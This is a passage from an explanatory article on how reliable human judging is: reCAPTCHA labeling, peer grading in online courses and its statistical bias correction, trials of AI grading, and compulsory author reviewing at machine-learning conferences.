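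The right answer is also less clearly defined. Commenters on Slashdot asked whether a sign includes its pole and whether a motorcycle includes its rider. One complained that the real task is to guess what the software classifies as a stop sign. If people do this, their answers tend to confirm the software's existing classifications, including its mistakes.

There is good evidence for some uses of the answers. Besides transcribing books and newspapers, people read house numbers and street names for Google Maps, according to SlashGear's *Street View And reCAPTCHA Teams Create Puzzle-Solving Algorithm*. The software company WingArc quotes Google's page for developers as saying that the time people spend on CAPTCHAs goes into "annotating images, and building machine learning datasets". The quotation establishes that Google used answers for machine learning, but not which models it trained.

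The common belief that reCAPTCHA's pictures of crosswalks and buses trained the self-driving cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, is a guess. The journalist Mark Healy asked engineers at other companies about it, and they thought it likely because nobody would throw away such valuable data. One suspected that Google used the answers only to double-check its own software. Waymo declined to confirm the belief and said it had many methods of labeling. In 2021 a Google spokesperson denied it and said the answers were used only to improve Google Maps. This fits poorly with the broader wording on the developer page, so neither statement settles the matter.

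Google was much more specific about Image Labeler, a tool for volunteers. It told them that their answers helped verify labels on images used to train models for products such as Google Photos, and that it shared some of the labels with outside researchers. This shows that Google found such labels useful for training, but they came from people who had chosen to label images.

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik go further and conclude that free labeling is part of reCAPTCHA's "true purpose". They argue that picture puzzles made little sense as security, because software could already solve them when Google introduced them, and that labeled pictures are valuable. This gives Google a motive, but it is not evidence of what Google did with the answers. They also estimate that the labels were worth $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion each time Google sold the full set, assuming that each of 250 billion puzzles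 produced a label worth what Google's labeling service charges. But in 2008 it took 2.7 puzzles to decipher one word, and nothing shows that Google ever sold the set.

hCaptcha, a rival service that also uses picture puzzles, is open about selling labels. According to hCaptcha's *How much is Google's bot detection really worth?*, companies bid for visitors' labor to get simple tasks done that are easy for people and hard for machines. The company argues that this gives it a reason to keep bots out, since its customers need human training data. That is a sales pitch, and it comes with no figures on how accurate the labels are.

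Google has since given up most of its freedom to use the answers. *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* (Sheik, 2026) announced that from April 2, 2026, Google would use the data only to provide and maintain reCAPTCHA and to keep its protection effective. Before that, according to Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google considered itself an independent controller of the data, meaning that it decided how to use the data. The new terms seem to rule out labeling pictures for maps or cars, but they would still allow Google to train software that detects bots.

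### How fast and accurate people are

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023), 1,400 paid Mechanical Turk participants completed 14,000 puzzles. They got 81% of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles right, whether the website had chosen the easy or the hard setting. On hCaptcha, they got 81% right on the easy setting and 71% on the hard one.

The researchers had no answer key for distorted text, so they showed each image to three people and used agreement, a measure of reliability, as a proxy for accuracy. At least two people typed the same thing for 65% of images, or 85% when the researchers ignored capitalization. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the scoring rule, even in a task as simple as copying four or five characters.

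The university study by Searles, Prapty and Tsudik got better results from people who didn't know they were in a study. For 13 months, students at the University of California, Irvine had to get past reCAPTCHA to create an account or recover a password. The researchers recorded 9,141 successful attempts, nearly all of them by 3,625 identifiable people. Google's records for the site show that people passed 93% of the picture puzzles.

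| Puzzle | Who solved it | Average time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two scanned words (2008) | Website visitors | 13 seconds | 96% passed |
| Distorted text (2023) | Paid participants | 9–15 seconds | 65% agreement, or 85% ignoring capitals |
| reCAPTCHA pictures (2023) | Paid participants | 15–26 seconds | 81% correct |
| reCAPTCHA pictures (2023) | Students creating or recovering accounts | 10 seconds | 93% passed |
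| hCaptcha pictures (2023) | Paid participants | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% correct |

The students may have done better because they needed the account, but they were also young, mostly studying computing, close to the university's network and always on the easy setting, which could also explain the difference. Other conditions, such as being unpaid or unhurried, may not matter much either way, since people solved 93.3% of a varied set of modern puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025). None of these studies compares required with voluntary solving.

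In a follow-up to the paid study, 174 of 574 participants quit before the end, even though they lost money by doing so. Those who thought they were testing account forms were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. The students couldn't realistically quit, because they needed the account for their courses. About 40% of the students surveyed afterward called the pictures annoying or very annoying, but this evidently didn't stop most students from answering correctly when a wrong answer would have kept them out.

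All these pass rates measure how often answers match what the service expects. United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI* describes how software can now solve the picture puzzles too, so the rates no longer show that a person did the work.

### Why essays and opinions are different

reCAPTCHA had an unusually easy kind of item to check. A scanned word has one correct reading, which almost nobody hits by luck. Reading it takes about six seconds, so there is little to gain from skipping it. And people who can read one faded word can usually read another, so a single control word says a lot about the answer next to it.

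Essay marks have none of these advantages. Suppose students grade essays from 0 to 10, and a mark counts as right if it is within one point of the instructor's. If the instructor gives 60% of the essays a 7, 8 or 9, a careless grader who gives every essay an 8 is right 60% of the time. Suppose attentive graders are right 80% of the time, and one grader in ten is careless. Without a check, 78% of marks are right. If the course keeps only the marks of students who graded one test essay correctly, 78.5% are right. For that small improvement, the course discards the marks of 220 of every 1,000 graders, 180 of whom were attentive.

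More test essays would better separate honest graders from careless ones, but each one takes an honest grader several minutes and produces no new mark. Careless graders save those minutes on every essay, so they also have more reason to learn which essays are tests, or to ask classmates who have already seen them.

Courses also can't safely make new test essays the way reCAPTCHA made control words. If the first three graders of the astronomy answer about winter share its misconception and all give it a 9, the 9 becomes the known answer, and the course rejects a student who correctly gives it a 2. Such shared mistakes were rare enough with words that the transcripts were still about as accurate as a professional's, but they are likely with essays on the questions that students find hardest.

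When raters are asked for opinions, test items can remove people just for being in the minority. Suppose 60% of people prefer short chatbot replies, 40% prefer long ones, and everyone answers attentively. If a developer uses a pair on which the majority chose the short reply as a test item, everyone who prefers long replies fails. The remaining raters all choose the short reply on the next pair, so a 60–40 split looks like unanimous agreement. A developer can still use test items with an obvious answer, such as a helpful reply against a string of random letters. These catch people who aren't reading at all, but someone who glances at both replies will pass and can then choose between two serious replies without reading either.

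## Peer grading in online courses

Staff in large courses can't grade everything, so they sometimes use essays to test how well students grade, even though essays make poor test items. In 2012, Stanford twice taught a free Coursera course on human-computer interaction, the design of software around the people who use it. Over the two runs, 5,876 students submitted at least one assignment, usually a step in designing a website. *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* (Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues, 2013) describes how these students graded one another.

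Staff first graded about a dozen submissions per assignment. Each student practiced on one of these, using a rubric that described poor to excellent work on each criterion, and then saw the staff's grade with an explanation. Students who came close to the staff's grade could start on their classmates' work. The others practiced again, up to five times, and then moved on even if their grades were still far off. Next, each student graded five submissions without seeing who had made them. One of the five was a test item that staff had already graded, but students didn't know this. Finally, they graded their own work. The median of the peer grades became the student's grade, unless the student's own grade was within 5% of it, in which case the student got the higher of the two.

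Students who hadn't finished grading by the deadline lost 20% of their own grade, so they could skip the grading and still keep the rest. A fifth of the students graded more than the required five submissions, but the accuracy figures don't separate these extra grades from the required ones. None of the studies in this section compares required grading with voluntary grading.

### How close students came to the staff

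Kulkarni and colleagues tested the peer grading on 99 submissions that staff had also graded. The typical submission had 160 student grades, so the researchers could draw five at random, take the median as the course would have done, and compare it with the staff grade. They did this 1,000 times for each submission. In the first run of the course, 43% of the medians were more than 10 percentage points from the staff grade. Piech, Do and colleagues (2013) report in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (massive open online courses) that some submissions got grades as much as 70 points from the staff's. In the second run, after the course had improved its rubrics, 34.5% of the medians were still more than 10 points off.

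Kulkarni and colleagues also report an average absolute difference of 3% between peer and staff grades, which can't be the average size of an error. If more than a third of peer grades are at least 10 points off, the average error is above 3 points even if all the others match the staff grades exactly. The 3% is more likely what remains after errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The staff grades were not perfect either, since only one staff member graded each submission. In a third run, three staff members graded each of 50 submissions, and all three grades were within 10 points of the submission's overall grade for only 42% of them. In the second run, all the peer grades were that close for just 17% of submissions. This comparison is a bit unfair to the students if more than three of them graded each submission, because all the grades are less likely to be close when there are more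 of them.

Whether such errors matter depends on what the grade is for. Kulkarni and colleagues think the grades weren't accurate enough for letter grades, because about 40% of assignments were a full letter off. But the course only awarded a certificate to students who averaged 80%, and many errors cancel over five assignments. They estimate that grading errors affected fewer than 45 students per run, about 6%. This estimate assumes that errors on different assignments are unrelated, which wouldn't be true for a student whose style classmates consistently underrate.

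### One grade or the average of five

A single peer grade can be nearly useless even when the average of several is fairly good. In *Peer Grading in a MOOC*, Luo, Robinson and Park (2014) measured the difference in a Penn State mapmaking course, also on Coursera. Each student designed a map that told a story, and classmates scored it from 0 to 12. The researchers analyzed the 1,825 maps that had received five peer grades each.

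They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the items. For single grades it was 0.262. About a quarter of the variation came from the maps and the rest from the graders. If single grades have reliability r and their errors are independent, the average of k grades has reliability

Rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

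With r = 0.262 and k = 5, this gives 0.64, the same as Luo and colleagues report for the average of five grades. Reaching 0.8 would take 12 graders per map.

The instructor also graded 93 of the maps. The correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.66 for the mean of the five peer grades and 0.62 for the median, compared with 0.34 for students' grades of their own maps. The peer correlations are quite good, since an average with a reliability of 0.64 can't be expected to correlate above 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) even with a perfect standard. They are probably a little too low, because the instructor graded months after the course and gave zeros to two maps that had gone offline by then. All five classmates had given those maps high scores, presumably because the maps were still online when they graded them.

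Students don't see any of this averaging. Someone who gets a 4, an 8 and an 11 for the same map will reasonably conclude that the graders don't know what they are doing. Similarly, Cho, Schunn and Wilson (2006) found that in peer assessment of writing, the combined ratings of at least four peers were as valid as an instructor's, but reliability looked very low to the student being graded.

Researchers can make the same mistake. García-Loro, Martín and colleagues (2020), in *Reviewing and Analyzing Peer Review Inter-Rater Reliability in a MOOC Platform*, studied 63 assignments on the platform of UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, where an assignment isn't complete until its author has reviewed other people's. They had 93,334 reviews of 27,745 submissions, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

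α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is read like kappa, but it works with numerical grades and any number of graders per submission. It averaged 0.23 over the 63 assignments. The highest value was 0.57, below the 0.667 often used as the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. García-Loro and colleagues conclude that the grades were untrustworthy and much less reliable than those in other studies.

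The comparison with other studies is misleading. Alpha describes single graders, but the 0.579 that the researchers cite from the mapmaking course is for the average of five graders, on only one of the four scoring criteria. The fair comparison is with 0.262, which is nearly the same as UNED's 0.23. UNED submissions had 3.4 reviews on average, and by the formula above, averaging that many gives a reliability of about 0.5. That is still too low for a grade that matters much, but it is about twice the published figure.

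Low alphas at UNED also don't always mean that graders disagreed. On one assignment, all the reviewers gave the same grade for 71% of submissions, but alpha was only 0.27. The most common review score at UNED was 5 out of 5, so this is the same problem as with the two people who clicked "good" on nearly every chatbot reply. UNED's staff didn't grade the submissions, so we can't tell how many deserved a 5.

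### Why more graders stop helping

Kulkarni and colleagues simulated different group sizes for the Stanford course:

| Student grades per submission | Median within 5 points of staff grade | Median within 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26% | 41% |
| 3 | 34% | 57% |
| 5 | 37% | 60% |
| 11 | 41% | 64% |

Increasing the number of graders from one to three helps a lot, but there is very little gain from five to eleven. Even with 101 graders, only about 68% of the medians would be within 10 points of the staff grade. Random errors have mostly canceled out by then, so the remaining difference is between the students' shared view and one staff member's grade.

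Piech and colleagues, using data from the same course, instead measured error against the average grade from all the students who had graded a submission. In the first run, the median of four grades was within 10 points of that average 81% of the time, while the median of five was within 10 points of the staff grade only 57% of the time. So a few students' grades can predict fairly well the average grade a hundred students would give, but that average often differs from the staff grade. Piech and colleagues think this is usually because the rubric was ambiguous, which would be partly the staff's fault. But students could also share a misunderstanding of the material, and it isn't possible to tell which is the cause from the grades alone.

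### Correcting for each grader's bias

Piech and colleagues tried to get more out of the same number of grades by estimating how each student grades. Their basic model is

observed grade = true grade + grader's bias + noise

or z = s + b + e. The true grade s belongs to the submission. The bias b is the number of points a particular grader tends to add or take away. The noise e is whatever error is left, which the model treats as random, normally distributed and zero on average. Some graders are noisier than others, so each has a precision τ, which is 1 divided by the variance of that grader's noise. A grader whose noise has a standard deviation of 5 points has a precision of 1/25, or 0.04.

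The model also makes some assumptions before it sees any grades. True grades are spread around a class average μ with precision γ, and the biases of all graders average zero. If the biases and precisions were known, the best estimate of a submission's true grade would be

ŝ = (γμ + Σ τᵥ(zᵥ − bᵥ)) / (γ + Σ τᵥ)

where the sums run over the graders v of that submission. In words, subtract each grader's bias from their grade, then take an average in which more precise graders count for more. The class average counts as one more grader.

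Suppose three students grade a website design in a class that averages 75, with a standard deviation of 10:

| | Grade | Bias | Corrected grade | Standard deviation | Precision | Share of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader A | 90 | +8 | 82 | 5 | 0.04 | 64% |
| Grader B | 70 | −6 | 76 | 10 | 0.01 | 16% |
| Grader C | 100 | +4 | 96 | 20 | 0.0025 | 4% |
| Class average | 75 | | 75 | 10 | 0.01 | 16% |

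The precisions add up to 0.0625, and the weighted estimate is 80.5. The median of the three original grades is 90. Correcting for bias but weighting the graders equally would give 84.7, because grader C would still pull the average up. The weighted estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√0.0625, or 4 points, so a course could send the submission to another grader if that was too uncertain.

In practice, nobody knows the graders' biases or precisions in advance. Estimates of the biases and the true grades depend on each other, so we alternate between them. We first treat the average grade of each submission as true and see which students usually grade above or below it. Then we correct for that, recalculate the true grades, and repeat until the estimates barely change. Piech and colleagues used two standard methods for this, one taking about five minutes and the other seven seconds, with almost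 identical accuracy. Similar models exist for yes/no and category labels.

This method can't detect a bias that everyone shares, such as the astronomy students' misconception about winter, because it assumes biases average out to zero. The model also gives each grader a single bias for the whole assignment, so it would miss a strategic rater who marks down one rival and grades everyone else fairly. It would also miss a pattern Kulkarni and colleagues found at Stanford, where students graded work from their own country 3.6% higher than work from other countries, even though they couldn't see names.

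### How much the correction gained

Piech and colleagues had 63,199 peer grades from the two runs of the Stanford course. They tested the model on the submissions that staff had included for checking. They hid a submission's grades while estimating everyone's bias and precision, then drew four of its grades at random and predicted its true grade, repeating this 3,000 times. They compared the predictions with the average grade from all the students who had graded the submission, not with the staff grade.

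| | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error, median of four grades | 7.95 points | 6.43 points |
| Typical error, bias correction only | 5.42 | 4.84 |
| Typical error, bias and individual precision | 5.40 | 4.81 |
| Typical error, best model | 5.30 | 4.73 |
| Within 10 points, median of four | 81% | 88% |
| Within 10 points, best model | 95% | 97% |

Typical error here means the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. It fell by 33% in the first run and by 26% in the second (the paper reports 31%, which doesn't match its own figures).

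Almost all of the gain came from the simplest version, which corrects for bias but treats every grader as equally precise. Estimating a separate precision for each grader added almost nothing, because each student graded only about five submissions. Five grades give a rough idea of how generous a grader is, but not of how erratic they are. In simulations, estimating individual precision made a notable difference only when students graded more than ten submissions each.

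This makes careless raters harder to find, because identifying them depends on knowing how precise they are. Using several assignments might not help much either. A student's bias on one assignment had a correlation of 0.33 with their bias on the next, but precision was much less consistent, so a student who grades erratically one week may be careful the next.

Some of the improvement may also come from pulling estimates toward the class average, which all the models do and the plain median doesn't, rather than from correcting for bias. Testing a model that pulled estimates toward the average but didn't correct for bias would have shown how much. The corrected grades were judged against the students' own consensus, so we can't tell from these results how much closer they came to the staff's grades.

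Adding a grader is a simpler way to reduce error, though it takes more work. With five grades per submission instead of four, the typical error fell to 4.19 points in the first run and 4.36 in the second. The model could help decide which submissions should get extra graders. After all grading was done, its confidence that a grade was within 10 points was at least 90% for fewer than half of the submissions. It had already reached that level for 15% of submissions after only two rounds, so some of their later graders could have graded less certain submissions instead.

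Courses can also deal with generous and harsh graders by asking students to rank submissions instead of scoring them. Someone who adds 8 points to everything still puts the submissions in the right order. *Scaling Success* (Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 122 studies of peer grading, cites several that found rankings more reliable than scores. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best of five submissions is good enough to pass.

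### Which students graded well

In the Stanford data, students who did well on an assignment were usually more reliable at grading it, although the very best were slightly less accurate than those just below them. Students with low grades tended to be more generous. The best students graded the worst submissions too low, and the worst students graded the best submissions too high. Students were least biased when grading work about as good as their own.

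Piech and colleagues' best model assumes that a grader's precision rises with the grader's own grade, at the same rate for everyone. It therefore needs only two numbers to describe precision across the whole class, rather than a separate estimate for each grader. As a side effect, a student's grade depends slightly on how well they graded others, which may encourage them to try harder. A student's earlier grades were correlated with their current one, but the researchers chose not to use them as a predictor because they thought everyone should start each assignment with a clean slate.

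Grading time was also related to reliability. Students who graded very quickly were unreliable and a little too generous. On most assignments, the most consistent grades came from students who spent about 20 minutes grading. Students who took longer were less consistent, perhaps because they were struggling to understand the work. Response times are a common way to screen for careless raters.

### Training and feedback

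Training against staff grades, as at Stanford, is usually called calibration. It can teach students the standard and show whose grades to trust. Paul and colleagues found 21 studies that weighted graders by how well they graded work with known grades. In one system, the correlation between peer and instructor grades rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after calibration. Other studies weighted graders by their past record or agreement with other graders. Paul and colleagues found no method that was best everywhere, and studies have rarely compared the methods directly.

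Kulkarni and colleagues at Stanford ran a randomized experiment with 756 students to test whether feedback makes peer grading more accurate. They told half the students whether their last grade for a staff-graded submission had been too high, too low or about right. The median peer grades from these students differed from the staff grade by 6.8% on average, compared with 7.7% for students who got no feedback. The gain is small, but the feedback requires no extra work from staff once they have graded those submissions.

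Feedback on accuracy helps students who are trying. In *Grading the Graders*, Lu, Warren and colleagues (2015) thought lack of effort was the bigger problem in their beginners' course on writing simple games in Python. The course took 20% off the grade of anyone who didn't grade their peers, and many students responded by giving everyone full marks. The researchers wrote software that found some of the faults in the games. When it found one that should have cost points, the student grader still gave full marks 53% of the time. When it found none, graders took off more than one point only 2% of the time.

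Lu and colleagues tested whether students would grade better if classmates judged their grading. They decided against using test items to catch poor graders, because students discussed each other's work on the course forum, where the items would soon become known. They also didn't see how to punish people who were only there to learn. They recruited 3,015 volunteers and randomly assigned them to three groups. In the largest group, 2,412 students rated other students' grading as good, neutral or bad, and later saw how others had rated theirs. A second group of 301 had their grading rated and saw the results, but didn't rate anyone else's. The remaining 302 graded as usual. The ratings carried no reward or penalty.

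The researchers counted a grading job as bad if it gave full marks to a game with a fault, took marks off a game without one, or contained no comments. On the second of the study's two assignments, 34.8% of jobs were bad in the group that rated others, 40.2% in the group that was only rated, and 41.6% in the control group. The group that rated others also wrote longer comments, and its comments stayed about 30% longer than the other groups' on the three assignments after the study ended.

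Being rated had no clear effect on its own. Lu and colleagues conclude that students improve when they see how much effort others put in, and that knowing someone is watching isn't enough. They suspect the same would be true of test items. This goes too far, because failing a test item can have consequences and these ratings had none. The two smaller groups also had only about 300 students each, so the study could have missed a modest effect of being rated.

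The benefit of rating others is probably also smaller than it looks. On the first assignment, before anyone's grading had been rated, the group that was going to rate others already did better, with 38.2% bad jobs compared with 40.9% in the control group. Lu and colleagues think these students felt special because they knew they were in the full version of the study. If we subtract this initial difference, rating others reduced bad jobs by about 4 percentage points instead of 7.

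It's also unclear how much of the improvement was in the grades. On the second assignment, the first group's average score for faulty games was only about 0.1 points lower than the other groups' scores, which were around 10.4. Fewer blank comment boxes may explain much of the drop in bad jobs. Fewer blank boxes help students who want feedback, but they don't do much for a course that needs accurate grades. The volunteers were also unusually diligent to begin with, and their typical comments were nearly three times as long as those of students who had submitted to the study by mistake.

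### Replacing classmates with AI

Coursera has started to replace peer grading with AI grading. Its *AI Grading in Peer Reviews* (2024) describes a trial in which an AI model graded about 300,000 submissions using the instructors' rubrics. Learners got a grade within a minute on average, compared with 15 hours from classmates. The AI's grades were only 3% lower on average than peer grades, but 72% of learners passed on their first attempt, compared with 88% under peer grading. The AI gave fewer perfect scores and more zeros.

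This could be because many classmates passed work without reading it, as some of the game-programming students seem to have done, or because the AI is too strict. Coursera doesn't compare either set of grades with an instructor's, so its figures don't show which was more accurate.

In *Large Language Models As MOOCs Graders* (2024), GPT-4 was given the instructor's answers and rubrics for three online astronomy courses, and its grades came closer to the instructor's than classmates' grades did. A later version, *Grading Massive Open Online Courses Using Large Language Models* (2024), found that this held even in the history and philosophy of astronomy, the hardest of the three courses for both people and AI to grade. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4.

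More recent studies compare AI with teachers instead of classmates. Poličar and Curk (2025), in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, found that AI given well-designed prompts graded about as accurately as teaching assistants in a bioinformatics course. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement with human markers depends on the model, the prompt and the institution.

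Averaging may help less with AI graders than with student graders. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) had a range of models grade over 6,000 programming submissions. The models agreed closely with one another but only moderately with the teachers, which suggests that they share errors an average can't remove. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) tested combinations of models on 180 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course, and simple combinations came no closer to the human grades. When models graded many reports within one long conversation, their standards also drifted away from the human graders', so a report's grade could depend on its place in the order.

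Some peer grades now come from AI even in courses that haven't adopted AI grading. The 2026 review *Students' Perceptions of Peer Grading* reports that students now complain about classmates who use ChatGPT to grade, in addition to older complaints about friends who favor each other and competitors who deliberately give low marks.

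## Authors who must review to have their papers considered

Like online courses, machine learning conferences make people judge one another's work, mainly because submissions have grown faster than the supply of reviewers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences (called NIPS until 2018), received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). In 2020, it required all authors to agree to review if asked, for the first time (Synced, 2020). The organizers wanted a larger pool of reviewers and a fairer division of the work.

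CVPR put more weight on fairness, arguing that people who benefit from having a paper accepted should do some of the reviewing. Its 2024 conference had about 9,000 reviewers and more than 30,000 authors.

### One reviewer per paper or every author

Some conferences require one author per paper to review, while others call on every qualified author. Most can punish reviewers who neglect this duty by desk-rejecting their papers, which means rejecting the papers whatever their merits.

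| Conference | Who must review | Penalty for neglect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2025 | One nominated author per paper | Late reviewers can't see the reviews of their own papers. Gross negligence can lead to desk rejection |
| ICML 2026 | One nominated reviewer per paper, and anyone with four or more papers | Possible desk rejection of all the reviewer's papers |
| CVPR 2025 | Every qualified author | Possible desk rejection |
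| ACL Rolling Review, from May 2025 | Every qualified author | No submitting in the next round |
| ACL Rolling Review, from October 2026 | One qualified person per paper, not necessarily an author | Desk rejection of the person's own papers and any they review on behalf of |

From April 2024, ACL Rolling Review, which organizes reviewing for the main computational linguistics conferences, required one volunteer reviewer for each paper. Its *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) explains that some big labs named the same senior author as the volunteer on all their papers, so they used far more reviewing than they contributed. Asking prolific authors to review in proportion to their submissions didn't solve this, and it was hard to coordinate because people in a large lab may not know about all of its papers.

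In May 2025 ACL Rolling Review therefore followed CVPR and required every qualified author to be available to review. To qualify, an author needed at least three papers in recognized conferences or journals, two of them in computational linguistics. A simulation suggested that each reviewer would get about four papers.

A year later there were too many papers for this rule as well. Between January and May 2026, submissions rose by 62%, from 10,518 to 17,087, while the number of qualified reviewers rose by only 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636. At three reviews per paper, that raises the average load from 3.7 to 4.8 reviews per reviewer. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* describes how the organizers lowered the requirements for reviewers and assigned extra reviews to authors with several papers. Some of these authors had asked for a low load on a form that turned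 out to apply only to volunteers. The organizers refused to reduce anyone's load, but they let authors withdraw their papers without the usual penalty. They acknowledged that the reviews might be worse as a result of all this.

Requiring every qualified author to review also doesn't cover authors who aren't qualified. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record. Since October 2026, a paper is guaranteed a review only if it comes with a qualified reviewer or chair. That person can serve for at most two papers and must vouch that the paper is good enough to be considered for a top conference. Other papers enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity.

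ACL Rolling Review used to excuse people for medical emergencies or parental leave, but not for a vacation, a sabbatical or being a dean. The new policy ended exemptions. Anyone who has an emergency must now find a qualified substitute, or the papers they serve for and the papers they co-wrote will not be considered.

### What happens to negligent reviewers

The mildest penalty is to withhold reviews. At NeurIPS 2025, authors who hadn't finished their reviewing couldn't see the reviews of their own papers, and neither could their co-authors. Koniusz, Chen and colleagues explain in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* that authors could lose at most the first five days of the period for replying to reviewers this way. The medical school's rule on grades had no such limit.

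Desk rejection is harsher, and conferences have used it sparingly. CVPR 2025 rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted. According to a forum post, CSPaper's *CVPR 2025 implements strict rules against irresponsible reviewers*, the reviewers responsible had abandoned their reviews or submitted extremely poor ones, some of them written by LLMs. The count excludes negligent reviewers' papers that would have been rejected anyway. NeurIPS 2025 overturned decisions in 11 cases because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

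EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference that uses ACL Rolling Review, sanctioned more people. EMNLP (2025) found 69 of its 13,048 reviewers, or about one in 190, "highly irresponsible". According to the decision letter quoted by CSPaper, the conference desk-rejected 82 of its 8,174 submissions as a result.

These counts don't measure how many reviews were bad. EMNLP punished only people who had at least three papers to review, submitted no reviews despite several reminders, and never reported an emergency or a delay. Someone who submitted three careless reviews on time would not have been punished. CVPR's rules covered one-sentence and irrelevant reviews, but CVPR told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, not to flag reviewers for misunderstanding something or holding a different opinion. That protects honest reviewers from false flags,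 but a careless review can also go unflagged if it is long enough and mentions the right topic.

Desk rejection also affects the negligent reviewer's co-authors. Some asked EMNLP to remove the reviewer from the author list and keep the paper, but EMNLP refused because this would have broken its rules on authorship. Conferences hope co-authors will make sure their colleagues do their reviewing. Co-authors can ask whether a colleague has submitted a review, but they can't easily check its quality, because rules such as ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* make information about papers under review confidential.

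Conferences can also share reviewers' bad records with each other. CVPR planned to share data on individual reviewers, including lateness, with the organizers of later conferences, and ICML may pass on the names of people who broke its ethics rules.

There are rewards as well. The top 25% of reviewers at ICML 2026 were to get free registration, as ICML announced.

NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* calls the 2025 penalties a successful pilot and extends them to area chairs who submit papers. But the organizers' account of the 2025 conference gives no figures comparing punctuality or review quality with earlier years, so we can't tell how much the penalties helped.

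### Authors compared with invited reviewers

To measure how the requirement affects reviews, a conference would have to compare people who review only because they must with people who would have reviewed anyway. The available comparisons are between ways of recruiting reviewers, so they don't measure this effect.

The earliest example comes from NIPS 2016, which asked for at least one author of each paper to volunteer as a reviewer. Of the conference's 3,242 reviewers, 1,176 were recruited this way, and 70% of those recruits were PhD students. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the results. The recruited authors gave scores similar to those from invited reviewers and agreed with one another about as well as invited reviewers did. They differed only in being slightly harsher about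 how clearly papers were written.

Each group of authors was asked to nominate someone willing to review, so these author-reviewers were not simply forced into it. Some may have been students whose supervisors volunteered them, but it's impossible to tell from the numbers how many.

The analysis also looked only at scores, and Stelmakh and colleagues point out that a review's quality depends largely on its text. A reviewer who gives a typical paper a typical score, with two vague sentences of explanation, will look fine in such an analysis, but the paper's authors will learn nothing from the review and the area chair will have no argument to weigh.

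NeurIPS 2020 is closer to a test of required reviewing, because every author had to agree to review if asked. Area chairs rated whether each reviewer met expectations. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports that they rated invited reviewers no higher than those recruited from among the authors. They rated less experienced reviewers slightly higher than more experienced ones. This is mildly reassuring about the requirement. But invited reviewers who submitted papers also had to agree to review, and many of the recruited authors might have volunteered if NeurIPS had asked without requiring it, so the comparison doesn't separate willing from unwilling reviewers.

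Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether ICML 2020 could find good reviewers among people it would normally turn away. They invited students and recent graduates, mostly from five top American universities, to review one paper each in a mock conference. Of the 187 who were given a paper, 134 submitted a review. The researchers picked the 52 whose reviews impressed everyone who evaluated them, and all 52 agreed to review for ICML. Only 12% of the 52 had enough publications and reviewing experience to nominate themselves in the normal way.

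The novices could ask a senior researcher questions. They also got examples, extra reminders and advice on common faults, such as writing about the authors instead of the paper. Mentoring all 52 took about half the work of being an area chair.

| | Novices | Invited reviewers | Self-nominated reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of reviewers | 52 | 2,060 | 952 |
| Average quality rating from area chairs (1–3) | 2.26 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
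| Average length of review, in characters | 4,759 | 2,953 | 2,647 |
| Took part in the discussion of a paper | 68% | 60% | 54% |
| Revised the review after the authors replied | 61% | 47% | 34% |

The area chairs didn't know which reviewers were novices. But the novices averaged 3.0 papers each, compared with 5.4 for everyone else, so they could have spent 80% longer on each paper in the same total time. They had also asked to review 99% of the papers assigned to them, compared with 88% for the others, so their papers suited them better. The trial can't separate these advantages from the effects of selection and mentoring.

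The trial shows that inexperienced people can review well if a conference picks them carefully and helps them. It didn't test compulsion, since the novices competed for the job, but it suggests that a conference could meet part of its need for reviewers by training people who want to review. The other reviewers delivered more than 95% of their assigned reviews, so penalties for missing reviews could improve little at a conference like this one.

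### Grading the reviews

The ICML trial relied on area chairs to judge reviews, and Goldberg and colleagues found that such judgments are easy to sway. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, they made padded versions of ten reviews by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract, and writing out the reviewer's answers to multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 but added no information. They then randomly assigned each of 458 reviewers and area chairs, none of whom had handled the papers, one version of one review to rate from 1 to 7.

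The padded reviews scored nearly half a point higher than the originals. When one person rated the padded version of a review and another rated the original, the padded version got the higher score 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If padding had no effect, that figure would be 50%. Raters even thought the padded reviews showed a better understanding of the paper.

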